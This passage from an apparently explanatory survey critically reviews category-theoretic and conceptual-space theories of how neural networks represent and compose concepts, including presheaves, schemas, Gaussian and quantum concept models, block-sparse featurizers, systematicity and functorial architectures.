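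Yuan defines a concept as a presheaf, roughly a record of a thing's relations to everything else. For an object in a category, the presheaf lists the arrows into it from every other object. The letter graphs show how this list can identify an object. A single point has five arrows into each of "L", "T" and "+", and a pair of linked points has eight into each, so neither distinguishes the letters. A bar of three points does, with 14 arrows into "L", 16 into "T" and 20 into "+" (counting those that fold the bar back on itself). A theorem called the Yoneda lemma guarantees that the complete pattern of arrows distinguishes any two objects unless they have identical structure. Some presheaves are concepts that correspond to no object in the category.

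A complex concept is the limit or colimit of a diagram of named objects, and a basic concept is a named object for which no such diagram exists. Yuan gives "love" and "time" as examples of basic concepts. Informally, a limit is a definition and a colimit is a collection of examples. For instance, "dynamic programming" can be an algorithm that splits a problem into smaller ones and solves them recursively (a limit), or the family that includes dynamic programming on one-dimensional arrays, two-dimensional arrays and graphs (a colimit).

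In Healy and Caudell's category, a colimit makes a more specific concept, because arrows run from the abstract to the specific, whereas in Yuan's example it combines specific cases into a general one. Readers therefore learn little from being told that a concept is a colimit unless they also know what the arrows mean.

Yuan's procedure for checking a concept works as follows:

1. A component called a limit extractor produces a definition or a set of examples for the concept. Yuan suggests that models such as ChatGPT already contain one, because a user can ask them to define a term.
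2. The procedure repeats this for every part, and stops at parts that the extractor cannot decompose. The result is a tree.
3. A person or another model checks that each decomposition in the tree is correct. Alternatively, the procedure samples tasks and compares the result for the whole concept with the combined results for its parts.
4. For training, the difference between those two results becomes an error, and the model's weights change to reduce it.

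Yuan's main theorem is that a model precisely understands a concept if every decomposition in the concept's tree is correct. Yuan assumes that the model already understands the parts at the ends of the tree, and also assumes the extractor and the checker rather than constructing them. The paper has no experiments and doesn't specify how many sampled tasks would be enough. The procedure also doesn't check for circular definitions, so it would never stop if the extractor defined two terms by each other.

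As written, the definitions make every named concept complex, including "love" and "time", and leave no basic ones. This is because a diagram can consist of a single object, and its colimit is then that object. Yuan presumably wants parts that are simpler than the whole, but the definition gives no criterion for "simpler".

Requiring a decomposition to work for every task creates a less obvious problem. By the universal property, arrows out of a "T" split into arrows out of its two bars, but arrows into a "T" don't split the same way. A three-point bar has six arrows into the vertical bar and six into the horizontal one, but 16 into the "T". The four extra arrows turn the corner at the join, using points from both bars. Because ordinary colimits work in only one direction, Yuan uses colimits of presheaves instead. But the colimit of the two bars as presheaves has only the 12 arrows into the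 separate bars, so it is not the letter "T".

The same is true of any named concept. If it equals a colimit of presheaves in Yuan's sense, its identity arrow must pass through one of the parts, and that part already contains a copy of the whole. The definition therefore excludes decompositions in which the whole has features that none of its parts has alone, which are the ones that make colimits attractive.

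### A category of schemas

De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Working Paper*, apply category theory directly to schemas. They want to describe an artificial agent whose knowledge consists of separate, reusable schemas, so that learning one thing disturbs the others as little as possible. Their schemas belong to five types:

- perceptual schemas turn sensor readings into observations
- motor schemas turn decisions into movements
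- goal schemas assign a value to an observation and a decision
- predictive schemas infer some quantities from others
- abstract schemas combine schemas of the other types

These types are the objects of a multicategory, which is like a category except that an arrow can have several inputs. The arrows are operators on schemas. One operator combines two schemas, side by side or in sequence. Another forms a general schema from two specific ones, such as a schema for opening doors from schemas for pushing and pulling them. A context operator makes one schema depend on others. For example, it can make the schema for paying the bill active only in a restaurant. Other operators split a schema, add one to a set or delete one.

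A functor sends each schema to an implementation, which consists of a modelling language and a space of parameters. Neural networks are one such language, with weights and biases as their parameters. The operator "Transform" moves an implemented schema to another language, and the operator "Update" changes its parameters, as learning does. A second functor gives each implemented schema a probabilistic meaning by specifying how likely each output is for every input.

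This separates what a schema does from how a system computes it, so a neural network and a table of numbers could implement the same predictive schema. However, the framework assigns a whole implementation to each schema, so it describes an agent made of labelled modules. It offers no way to find schemas in a network that lacks these labels, such as the room network.

The framework is unfinished, and de los Riscos and colleagues list the proofs of the operators' properties as work in progress. Some of the definitions also conflict. The operator that splits a schema has two outputs, but an arrow in a multicategory can have only one. Applying the same "update" twice is supposed to have no more effect than applying it once, but the paper's main worked example depends on repeating it.

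That example is value iteration, a standard method for estimating how much future reward each situation offers. Suppose there is only one situation, every step earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay halves a reward's value. Each update then replaces the old value with 1 + 0.5 × the old value. Starting from 0, the value becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2. If the second update had no effect, the value would stay at 1.

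De los Riscos and colleagues prove that a square commutes for value iteration. Updating the stored parameters and then reading off the values gives the same result as reading off the values and then applying the standard formula. This lets them use the known proof that the formula converges. Their example stores values in a table with a separate entry for each situation. In a neural network, situations share weights, so updating the value of one situation usually changes the values of others, and the square need not commute.

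They also hope to prove that their operators can never collapse different schemas into one, but for now this is a goal.

### Whether the formalism only relabels

A common objection to all this work is that almost anything can be restated in terms of categories. Faraone's doctoral thesis, *Analogies, Metaphors, Allegories*, itself uses category theory for AI. In it, Faraone accepts that the rules for categories and functors are so basic that nearly every mathematical idea can be restated in terms of them, and that doing so does not automatically bring new insight.

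Two theorems make the objection more precise. *Freedom is all you need* (2026) notes that any small category (one with a set of objects and a set of arrows) has a faithful copy among discrete spaces, which are essentially plain sets of points. Finding such a copy of someone's concepts therefore shows nothing special about those concepts. *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors* (2026) proves that a certain kind of functor can describe any dense floating-point network architecture (one in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer). Since all these architectures have such a description, having one does not show that a network contains schemas.

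Defenders of category theory reply that its generality makes it useful. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, in *Position* (2024), argue that deep learning lacks a bridge between the constraints a network should satisfy and the code that implements it. They show that one categorical theory covers known constraints, such as those based on symmetry, as well as the implementations of many existing architectures. This is a reasonable defence of category theory as a language, since physicists use algebra, which no experiment could refute, to write equations that experiments can refute. But a theory of how networks form concepts also has to make claims that experiments can refute, and recovering architectures that engineers had already built does not test such a claim.

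Bruno Gavranović's earlier thesis, *Compositional Deep Learning* (2019), shows how equations can constrain what a network learns. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) describes a schema in the thesis as a category generated by a graph together with some equations. A concept is a functor that maps this category to sets and fits the data, and training searches for a network that approximates this functor. Gavranović used the framework to design and test a network that learns to insert objects into images and delete them without training on matched pairs of images. For such a task, an equation can require that inserting an object and then deleting it restores the original image, so a network that alters the background in the process violates the equation.

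| Proposal | What would count against it | Test on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Healy and Caudell | An input that activates a concept's node but not the nodes for its more abstract parts | ART-1 with added limits, on multispectral images |
| Yuan | For one decomposition, a task on which the whole and its parts give different results; for the general theory, nothing specific | None |
| de los Riscos and colleagues | Nothing specific yet, apart from contradictions in the definitions | None; the value-iteration proof uses tables |
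| *Compositional Deep Learning* | A trained network that violates the schema's equations | A network that inserts and deletes objects in images |

In both tested cases, the researchers used category theory to design the network. It would be harder to show that a network trained without such a design glues its concepts together, but the pushout for buying suggests an experiment. Suppose a language model is told that Maria bought a sofa from her brother. If it represents the purchase as two acts of giving glued together, it uses one representation of Maria for both the giver of the money and the receiver of the sofa. Replacing that representation with one of Omar should change the model's answers about who paid and who owns the sofa. If the model instead stores two unconnected acts of giving that each mention Maria, replacing her in one should change only one answer.

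The experiment would be difficult because the edits to GPT-OSS suggested that a language model spreads information about a word's role across the vectors for many words. An edit that missed some of those vectors could make one shared representation look like two separate ones.

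## Coloured shapes as combinations of separate domains

A small red circle combines a size, a colour and a shape, each of which can change while the others stay the same. These are properties of the whole figure, unlike the two bars of a "T", which are separate parts. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors built a theory of concepts on combining properties in this way. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, restated the theory in terms of category theory and trained networks to learn such concepts from pictures.

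### Concepts as regions

In Gärdenfors's theory, an object is a point in a space and a concept is a region of that space. The axes are qualities such as hue, size and pitch. Gärdenfors calls a group of inseparable qualities a domain. For example, *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* puts pitch and volume in one domain, because people cannot perceive one without the other. Hue, saturation and brightness make up the domain of colour, and size is a domain of its own.

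A property such as "red" is a region in a single domain. Hernández Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* describes a concept such as "apple" as a set of regions in several domains, with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the regions are correlated, such as that green apples tend to be sour.

Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that the region for a natural property is convex, which means that any point between two members is also a member. If two shades are both red, so is every shade between them. He supports the proposal with experiments on how people divide up colours and with an argument about learning. Someone who has seen a few reds can infer that the shades between them are also red, whereas learning a region of arbitrary shape might require examples from every part of it.

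*Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces* points out that most of the evidence comes from single domains like colour. With several domains, the meaning of "between" depends on how one measures distance. *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces* notes that size and age are arguably separate dimensions, so the distance between two points should be the difference in size plus the difference in age. A point is then "between" two others if it lies anywhere in the rectangle they span. If the concept "child" includes a two-year-old who is 85 cm tall and a twelve-year-old who is 150 cm tall, convexity would require it to include a two-year-old who is 150 cm tall. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) therefore replaces convex regions with star-shaped ones, which only have to include the points between each member and some central point.

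The theory is also best suited to perception. In *Representing actions and functional properties in conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors acknowledges that people classify chairs, clocks and telephones by what they are for, and he suggests ways to extend the theory to such cases.

### Wires and boxes

Tull and colleagues combine domains using a monoidal category, where objects and arrows can also be placed side by side. This operation is written ⊗. If one arrow changes a figure's colour and another changes its size, placing them side by side gives an arrow that changes both. The tensor product that Smolensky used for binding is one example of ⊗, and pairing coordinates is another.

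A string diagram is a drawing of such a category. Other researchers use string diagrams of whole networks to explain them, but here the diagrams define what a concept is.

| Drawing | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wire | A domain | Colour |
| Box with wires in and out | A process | Darkening a colour |
| Box with only outgoing wires | An instance | The colour and size of one figure |
| Box with only incoming wires | A concept | "Red" |
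| Instance joined to a concept, with no loose wires | A number | How well the figure fits "red" |

The drawings also save algebra. Suppose a figure's colour goes through process *f* and then *g*, while its size goes through *h* and then *k*. One can describe each domain from start to finish and put the results side by side, or describe both first steps together and then both second steps. A monoidal category requires the two descriptions to be equal:

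(*g* ∘ *f*) ⊗ (*k* ∘ *h*) = (*g* ⊗ *k*) ∘ (*f* ⊗ *h*)

In a string diagram, both sides of this equation are the same picture, with two boxes on the colour wire and two on the size wire.

"Small red" is drawn as two separate boxes, "small" on the size wire and "red" on the colour wire. Tull and colleagues call this a product concept. A concept that depends on how colour and size are related needs a single box across both wires that can't be split into two.

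### "Small red" in numbers

Real concepts have vague edges, so Tull and colleagues let membership range from 0 to 1. In their first model, membership in one domain follows a Gaussian, or bell curve:

*C*(*z*) = exp(−(*z* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²)

Here *z* is the figure's position in the domain, *μ* is the most typical value, and *σ* controls how quickly membership falls as *z* moves away from *μ*. In an invented example, "red" has *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 0.5 on the colour axis, and "small" has *μ* = 1 and *σ* = 1 on the size axis. A figure with colour 2.5 and size 1.5 has a membership of exp(−0.5) = 0.61 in "red" and exp(−0.125) = 0.88 in "small". Its membership in "small red" is the product, 0.61 × 0.88 = 0.54.

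The product fails for a concept like "strawberry on the plant", since young strawberries are small and green and ripe ones are large and red. Let colour run from green (−1) to red (+1) and size from small (−1) to large (+1), with *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1 for both. A Gaussian can also include a correlation *ρ* between the two axes:

*C*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) / 2(1 − *ρ*²))

| Fruit | Colour, size | Product (*ρ* = 0) | Correlated (*ρ* = 0.8) |
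|---|---|---|---|
| Small green | −1, −1 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Large red | +1, +1 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Small red | +1, −1 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Large green | −1, +1 | 0.37 | 0.007 |

No choice of *μ* and *σ* can fix the product. In any product concept, the memberships of the first two fruits multiply to the same number as those of the last two, because each pair includes "red", "green", "small" and "large" once. If the first two each score 0.57, the last two must multiply to 0.57² ≈ 0.32, so at least one of them scores 0.57 or more.

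The correlated concept is still convex under ordinary straight-line distance, since its members form a tilted oval. But it is not a product, so a network that stores one Gaussian per domain cannot represent it.

### Learning the Gaussians from pictures

Tull and colleagues generated pictures that each showed one figure on a black background. The figure was a square, triangle or circle, in red, green or blue, in one of three sizes and at one of three heights. They used 3,000 pictures for training, 300 for development and 300 for testing. Each training picture had four labels, such as "blue, small, circle, top".

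Their network is a variational autoencoder, which squeezes each picture through a short list of numbers and then tries to redraw it. Training works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the picture into a Gaussian on each of six axes. Four axes belong to the domains, and two spare ones can hold any other variation.
2. The program picks a point at random from these Gaussians, and the decoder redraws the picture from that point.
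3. One part of the error measures how far the new picture differs from the original.
4. The other part measures how far the encoder's Gaussian on each domain axis differs from the Gaussian for that picture's label. For a blue figure, this compares the colour axis with the Gaussian for "blue".

An ordinary variational autoencoder compares every picture with the same fixed bell curve. In this version, each of the 12 labels has its own curve, and training adjusts its centre and width. The 12 curves can describe 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 kinds of figure.

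To classify a picture in each domain, the network picks the label whose Gaussian is closest to the encoder's. On the development pictures, it was right every time for colour and shape and over 98% of the time for size and position. Accuracy on the test pictures was similar. Tull and colleagues consider this an easy task for an image network and used it to check that the learned concepts were usable.

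They also changed one number at a time and had the decoder draw the result. Moving along the size axis made a red circle grow while it stayed red, round and centred. Moving along the shape axis produced figures partway between a triangle and a circle, and between a circle and a square, although the training pictures contained no such intermediate shapes. These edits show that the decoder uses the axes separately, although in one training run the size axis also carried some information about colour.

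In a second dataset with seven colours, the network arranged them along the axis in the order blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow and green. The labels did not encode any order, so the network must have learned it from the pictures. Hues form a circle, which has to break somewhere to fit on a line, and it broke between green and blue, where the training colours had their widest gap.

Tull and colleagues sorted the labels into four domains and assigned an axis to each before training began, so the network did not discover the domains itself. They point out that without labels, nothing in an ordinary variational autoencoder pushes its axes to match domains. Earlier work by Irina Higgins and others tried to encourage such a match by giving more weight to the second part of the error. Researchers still disagree about how much supervision the task needs.

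The test was also a weak check of composition. The training and test pictures came from the same random generator, so the 81 combinations averaged about 37 training pictures each. A stronger test would withhold every small red circle from training and then show the network one. The model can also represent only one figure at a time. It has a single colour axis, so it could not represent a red circle next to a blue square, which is the two-lamps problem again.

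### Red circles and blue squares

The second model replaces the Gaussians with quantum states. *Formalising and Learning a Quantum Model of Concepts* (2023) had already presented this version by itself. Each domain gets one qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, whose state one can picture as a point on a sphere. An image network converts the picture into rotations that place one point on each of four spheres. A concept such as "red" is another point on the colour sphere, and membership depends on the angle *α* between the two points:

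*C* = cos²(*α*/2)

Membership is 1 when the points coincide and 0 when they are on opposite sides. For training, Tull and colleagues added 3,000 wrong descriptions of the pictures, each wrong in every domain. The model classified the test pictures with 100% accuracy for colour and shape, 97% for size and 96% for position. They ran all of this as a simulation on an ordinary computer and do not claim that the brain uses quantum processes.

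The quantum model violates Gärdenfors's rule of convexity. Points 120°, 180° and 240° around the sphere from a concept have memberships of 0.25, 0 and 0.25, so the middle point fits the concept worse than the points on either side.

To test correlated domains, Tull and colleagues invented the "twike", which is either a red circle or a blue square. A product concept combines an independent concept for each domain, so one that fully accepts both kinds of twike must also accept red squares and blue circles. The model could not learn the twike with a product concept. After the researchers added operations that entangle the colour and shape qubits, so that the concept no longer splits into one part per domain, the model classified every test picture correctly. About 20% of the training pictures were twikes, and the image network stayed fixed while the new concept was trained.

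This result shows that the concept needs a connection between the domains, but not that the connection has to be quantum. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that "red circle or blue square" is also just a sum of two products, much like the sum of bound pairs that represents a "b". They left open whether the Gaussian model could learn twikes if it allowed correlations. One tilted Gaussian could cover both kinds of twike, but it would also cover a purple figure halfway between a circle and a square. In a convex concept, if a red circle and a blue square each score 0.9, the halfway figure must score at least 0.9. A convex concept cannot consist of two separate regions, so "twike" is not a natural concept by Gärdenfors's standard.

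A model can also reach high accuracy with a poor representation. The quantum model learned "red or blue" perfectly with a single point on the colour sphere, which presumably represents one colour between the two. That works when green is the only alternative, but Tull and colleagues expect it to fail with more colours.

### Concept regions in a trained vision model

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) supplied no domains and looked for regions in networks that other people had trained on natural images. The work comes from Goodfire, which sells a platform for inspecting and modifying AI models, and some of the researchers are also at Harvard, Stanford or Brown. A related post by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, cites Gärdenfors as an earlier proponent of the idea that concepts are regions.

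Their method modifies the sparse autoencoder, a standard tool that describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A direction can register how strongly a concept is present, but not which variety of it. The new method, a block-sparse featurizer, groups the directions into blocks:

1. An encoder converts the activation vector into many short lists of numbers, one for each block.
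2. The method computes the length of each list, keeps the few longest and sets the others to zero. (One of the three variants shrinks every list instead, which removes the short ones.)
3. A decoder multiplies the remaining numbers by their blocks' directions and adds up the results.
4. Training reduces the difference between this sum and the original activation vector.

The length of a list measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block records the variety. For instance, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so they indicate the same concept at the same strength but in different varieties. In one image of a rabbit, a single block covers the face, with the nose and eyes at different positions in the block.

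Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial vectors, each the sum of four out of 128 known shapes, such as line segments, circles and spheres. A block captured between 93% and 97% of the variation in its shape, compared with about 53% for the sparse autoencoder. This confirms that the method works when the data are sums of such shapes, as it assumes.

Fel and colleagues then applied the method to DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without labels. They compared blocks with single directions by counting the bits needed to describe an activation vector to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because naming one block identifies several directions at once. With four blocks of two directions each, naming one active block takes 2 bits, whereas naming any two of eight separate directions takes log₂ 28 ≈ 4.8 bits. In the main variant, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single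 directions at every setting, and two to four directions per block worked best. In another variant, the best number was between one and three, and they warn against relying on any exact value.

They also report that, averaged over 32,000 concepts in DINOv3, a concept has two to four dimensions, even when a block has 16 available. This figure depends on the measure, which gives little weight to dimensions with small variation. On a second measure in the same paper, blocks of 16 use about ten dimensions in two of the variants and fewer than three in the other. The claim that most concepts need more than one dimension is therefore safer than the specific number.

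One result from Fel and colleagues resembles the separation of domains in the shapes experiment. They rendered 12 three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around them. Among the blocks that changed with the light, one followed the brightness of the scene and another followed the shadows, whichever object was in the picture. DINOv3 seems to represent lighting separately from the identity of the object, although nobody gave it labels for either.

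The regions they found are often not convex in the ordinary sense. In an older vision model, InceptionV1, single neurons respond to curves at particular angles, but a single block covered all the angles, and its main component traced a circle. The point halfway between two opposite points on a circle is its centre, which represents no angle at all. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small network that predicts pictures of a car in a valley and represents the car's position along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved them in a straight line, which leaves the curve, the picture became garbled at some points. Gärdenfors's rule could still apply if "between" means along the curve, but then a researcher has to find the curve before testing the rule.

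Changing the position in a block can also change a model's output. In the image generator SDXL, Fel and colleagues found a block for pretzels, and changing the position in it changed the pretzel's twist. Changing positions in other blocks altered the brim of a hat or the milk pattern on a coffee. This is evidence that the generator uses the regions, but the paper gives selected pictures rather than a success rate. The axes within a block had no clear individual meaning, unlike the colour and size axes that Tull and colleagues assigned in advance.

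*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the comparison between blocks and single directions to models that control robots. Fel and colleagues do not expect blocks to suit every network and suspect that language and video need other structures.

A block also has much less structure than a schema. In DINOv3, the method describes each patch of an image separately, as a sum of concepts. It can find ears on one patch and a face on another, but it has no slot for the relation between them, so in a picture of two rabbits it would not record which ears belong to which face.

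## Systematicity and the preservation of composition

People who can recognise a red circle and a blue square can also recognise a blue circle and a red square. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that only a mind built on symbols explains why people who have one of these abilities also have the other. In *Categorial Compositionality*, Phillips and Wilson (2010) reply that symbols do not explain this either, and offer an explanation from category theory. More recent work applies a related idea to neural networks, claiming that a network generalises to new combinations when it preserves composition, as a functor does.

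### Two grammars for John and Mary

Phillips and Wilson compare two grammars. In the first, a sentence consists of an agent, the word "loves" and a patient, and either John or Mary can be the agent or the patient. A system with these rules can produce all four possible sentences. If any rule is missing, it can produce none of them.

The second grammar also uses each name as both subject and object, but it produces "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". Its rules could be "John loves anyone" and "anyone loves Mary", which allow only three of the four sentences the two names can form. Both grammars build sentences from reusable symbols, so the symbolic theory needs a further assumption to explain why people's minds resemble the first grammar.

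The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa had argued that such an assumption is ad hoc if its only purpose is to fit the data. He compares it to the epicycles that astronomers added to the Earth-centred theory of the planets to explain why some planets seem to move backwards at times. In the Sun-centred theory, the backward motion follows from the positions of the planets.

Neural networks have the same problem, since some weights make a network systematic and others do not. Phillips and Wilson add that learning does not solve it, because the standard networks of the time often failed to generalise in the required way. In *Categorial Compositionality II* (2011), they raise another difficulty for symbolic accounts. A mind could write the relation before the names in some thoughts and after them in others, and its rules for reading one format would then fail on the other. Only a convention of using the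 same format throughout prevents this.

Defenders of symbols can answer that the lopsided grammar is not the "canonical" kind they mean. Phillips (2019), in *Sheaving*, objects that it is unclear what makes a form of composition canonical or why minds should have it.

### One arrow through a product

The alternative starts from the categorical product. A product of two objects *A* and *B* is an object *A* × *B* with two arrows, *p*₁ to *A* and *p*₂ to *B*, called projections. If any object *Z* has an arrow *f* to *A* and an arrow *g* to *B*, there must be exactly one arrow *u* from *Z* to *A* × *B* for which

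*p*₁ ∘ *u* = *f* and *p*₂ ∘ *u* = *g*

Let *Z* be the set of four sentences, and let *A* and *B* both be the set containing John and Mary. The arrow *f* gives the agent of each sentence, and *g* gives the patient. The product is the set of four ordered pairs of names. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign a pair to each sentence, but only one satisfies both equations. It sends "John loves Mary" to (John, Mary) and "Mary loves John" to (Mary, John). A mind that uses this product and these projections cannot represent the first sentence correctly and the second incorrectly.

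The commentary *Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls* gives the general explanation that each ability in a related group is the composition of a universal arrow, shared by the whole group, with an arrow specific to that ability. Here the projections are shared, and each input has its own arrow into the product. Anyone who has the shared part and can compose it with the specific arrows has every ability in the group.

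Phillips and Wilson do not think a product alone is enough. The numbers 1 to 4 would also be a product, given one table that lists each number's agent and another that lists its patient. But the meaning of "3" would not be systematically connected to the meanings of "John" and "Mary". They therefore use a functor that builds the pairs from the names. This still allows two orders, agent first or patient first, and a mind that mixed them would sometimes mistake the person loved for the lover.

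They exclude the mixture by using an adjunction, a pair of functors in opposite directions that match the arrows of two categories one to one. The diagonal functor copies an object, turning *Z* into the pair (*Z*, *Z*), and the product functor turns the pair (*A*, *B*) into *A* × *B*. The adjunction matches every pair of arrows from *Z* to *A* and *B* with one arrow from *Z* to *A* × *B*. In the example, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign an agent to the four sentences and 16 ways to assign a patient, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of arrows, the same as the number of arrows from *Z* to the product. Once the mind represents one sentence with the agent first and reads it in that order, the same order applies to the others. Storing the patient first would work equally well if the mind did so throughout.

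### Carrying a schema to new symbols

Phillips and Wilson apply the same reasoning to an experiment in which people transferred a schema to new fillers. In each task, participants saw a string of three letters with a shape and had to predict another string. They learned the correct answers from feedback. One task had these answers:

| Shape | NEJ | POB | KEF | BEJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | POB | NEJ | BEJ | KEF |
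| Circle | BEJ | KEF | POB | NEJ |

The next task had new strings and new shapes but the same structure. If the first two trials show that a cross turns GUD into QAD and a triangle turns GUD into REZ, then GUD corresponds to NEJ, QAD to POB and REZ to BEJ. The remaining string, JOQ, must correspond to KEF. Because the square turned BEJ into KEF, the cross must turn REZ into JOQ, and the other answers follow in the same way.

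After learning earlier tasks, the 48 participants made an average of 2.00 errors in eight trials on tasks with this structure, and 2.67 on tasks with a cyclic structure. Participants can only guess the first two answers, so these results are close to the best possible.

In categorical terms, participants need a map from the old task to the new one that makes a square commute. Applying a shape and then translating the resulting string must give the same result as translating both the shape and the string and then applying the new shape. Several maps satisfy this condition, including one that merges the four old strings into two and so gives no predictions for REZ or JOQ. Once the first two trials have fixed the correspondences, only one map remains.

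This describes exactly what participants transferred, but any learner that found the structure of the table would make the same predictions, whether or not its mind contained an adjunction. Phillips and Wilson also make a riskier claim, that the thought of children younger than about five is not systematic. They infer this from their earlier work, which attributed several reasoning abilities that children acquire at around that age to the ability to compute products and their duals. Some memory studies support the claim, but Phillips and Wilson acknowledge that nobody has tested it directly.

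### Symbols, vectors and playing cards

Products also exist in categories of continuous spaces and of vector spaces, so Phillips and Wilson conclude that their explanation does not depend on whether representations are symbolic. For example, with Smolensky's matrices for "b" and "d", described earlier, unbinding with the two roles provides the two projections, and for any two fillers exactly one matrix gives both of them back. An investigator therefore cannot use the explanation to determine which format a brain or network uses.

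The later work on sheaves also covers cases where people are not systematic. A sheaf attaches data to regions of a space and requires the data to agree wherever regions overlap. "Sheaving" turns incomplete data into the nearest sheaf. In Phillips's example, the regions are sets of labels and the data are playing cards. Suppose someone knows only the queen of hearts and the two of spades. If rank and suit are separate regions, sheaving adds the queen of spades and the two of hearts. If the person knows all 13 ranks and four suits, sheaving produces all 52 cards. If the only region is rank and suit together, each card is treated as an indivisible whole and sheaving adds nothing.

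As with the numbers 1 to 4, the representation of a card does not need separate symbols for its rank and suit. The numbers 1 to 52 would work, as long as there are functions that recover the rank and suit from each number.

Phillips also uses sheaving for binding. Suppose one table lists the colour at each location in a scene, and another lists the shape. Joining the rows that share a location gives a red square and a blue triangle, and excludes a red triangle, which was not in the scene. This join is a pullback, a product restricted to pairs that match on a shared property. A pullback could keep the two lamps apart in the same way if the network already stores each property with its location.

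### Whether the choice of category is arbitrary

Phillips and Wilson discuss one form of the objection that their account also depends on an arbitrary choice. If the set of agents contained John and Mary but the set of patients contained only Mary, the product would omit "John loves John". They reply that John and Mary are the same sort of thing and so belong to one object, which the diagonal functor copies. Every element in a category has to belong to some object, so they regard this assumption as part of the theory rather than an ad hoc addition. They concede that they assert which elements belong together and do not explain how a mind comes to sort them that way.

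Phillips and Wilson's second and more troublesome concession is that language often allows some combinations but not others. For such cases, they suggest restricting the product with other universal constructions, such as the equaliser, which keeps the members of a set on which two functions agree. If one function gives 1 to every pair of names, and another gives 0 to (Mary, John) and 1 to the other three pairs, their equaliser contains exactly the three sentences of the lopsided grammar. In the category of sets, an equaliser can pick out any selection of sentences, so the existence of a universal construction does not favour a systematic grammar over a lopsided one. Phillips and Wilson ask for "principled" restrictions, but the principle has to come from outside their theory.

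The card example has the same difficulty. Phillips used the two arrangements of regions to model an experiment in which people learned to match pairs of letters with coloured shapes. Some participants generalised and others did not. The model describes both groups, but the modeller chooses the regions according to what each group did. To explain the difference, a theory would also have to predict who learns which regions.

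The categorical account still explains more than a list of separate rules, because a single assumption covers every sentence in the group and excludes mixed orders. Phillips and Wilson also say that a domain where people are systematic but no suitable adjunction exists would count against it. However, the assumption that the mind implements this product rather than a restricted one needs independent evidence, just as the choice of grammar does. In *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture*, Phillips and Wilson (2016) still maintain that only their rivals need arbitrary assumptions. Another paper, *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, describes consensus on an explanation as elusive as ever.

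### Generalisation as a functor

Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, turns from explaining minds to designing networks. The proposal is that a network *D* generalises to new combinations if it satisfies

*D*(*w*₁ · *w*₂) = *D*(*w*₁) ⊕ *D*(*w*₂)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are inputs, the dot joins them, and ⊕ joins the outputs. This is the functor rule for categories whose objects can be placed side by side. A second condition, called descent, requires different inputs with the same meaning to lead to equivalent outputs.

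In Sargsyan's task, a network draws loops on a surface by producing points along the path. The letters *a* and *b* each stand for a loop that starts and ends at the same point, and a string such as *aab* means following the loops in that order. On a torus, the surface of a ring, one loop goes around the tube and the other around the hole. The path *ab* can slide into *ba* without leaving the surface, so the two count as equivalent.

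The design comes from a higher inductive type, a description that lists a starting point, the basic loops, and the rules for which combinations are equivalent. A separate small network draws each basic loop, and a fixed operation joins the drawings end to end. For each equivalence rule, another network can learn to deform one path into the other.

The equation is guaranteed to hold for every setting of the weights and every length of string. The proof is short because joining lists of points involves no learning. If the network draws *a* and *b* well, it can also draw *abba* well without having seen it. But the equation can hold even when the parts are wrong. A network that produced an empty drawing for every string would satisfy it too, like the functor that sent every height difference to zero. Sargsyan's design separately requires each loop to go around the surface in the right way.

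### What the theorem about attention excludes

Sargsyan also argues that no network that combines its inputs through standard attention can satisfy both conditions exactly. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a network satisfies both conditions, and take two different strings that mean the same thing.
2. Put the same first part in front of each. By the two conditions, the two complete outputs must be identical.
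3. Attention lets the positions in the first part take in information about the letters that follow, and those letters differ.
4. The outputs for the first part therefore differ, which contradicts step 2.

Step 4 does not hold for every set of weights. For example, it fails if the weights that determine what attention passes on are all zero, because attention then has no effect. A more general version of the theorem, which drops the condition about equivalent strings, therefore covers only typical weights.

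The comparison with the concatenating design is also uneven. Descent in the theorem about attention requires equivalent strings to give identical outputs, whereas the guarantee for the concatenating design requires only that one path can be deformed into the other. The concatenating design also fails the stricter standard, because drawing *a* then *b* gives a different path from drawing *b* then *a*. In the torus experiment, the concatenating networks avoid this by taking only the number of *a*s and *b*s as input and always drawing the *a*s first. They therefore draw the same path for *ab* and *ba*, but no longer follow the order of the string.

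A more basic issue is whether the parts of a task should be independent. Sargsyan says the results apply to SCAN, the artificial command language from the earlier experiments on role learning. Concatenation works for "jump and walk", which means a jump followed by a walk. But in "jump twice", which means two jumps, "twice" adds no action of its own. The meaning is still compositional, because a rule can repeat whatever comes before "twice". However, a network that produced each word's output separately could not apply that rule.

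Sargsyan's corollary is weaker than the paper's closing claim that attention-based networks "cannot learn this structure". According to the corollary, such networks can learn composition only approximately, with no guarantee for longer inputs. Their accuracy on those inputs may fall gradually, suddenly or not at all, and only experiments can show which.

### Loops on three spaces

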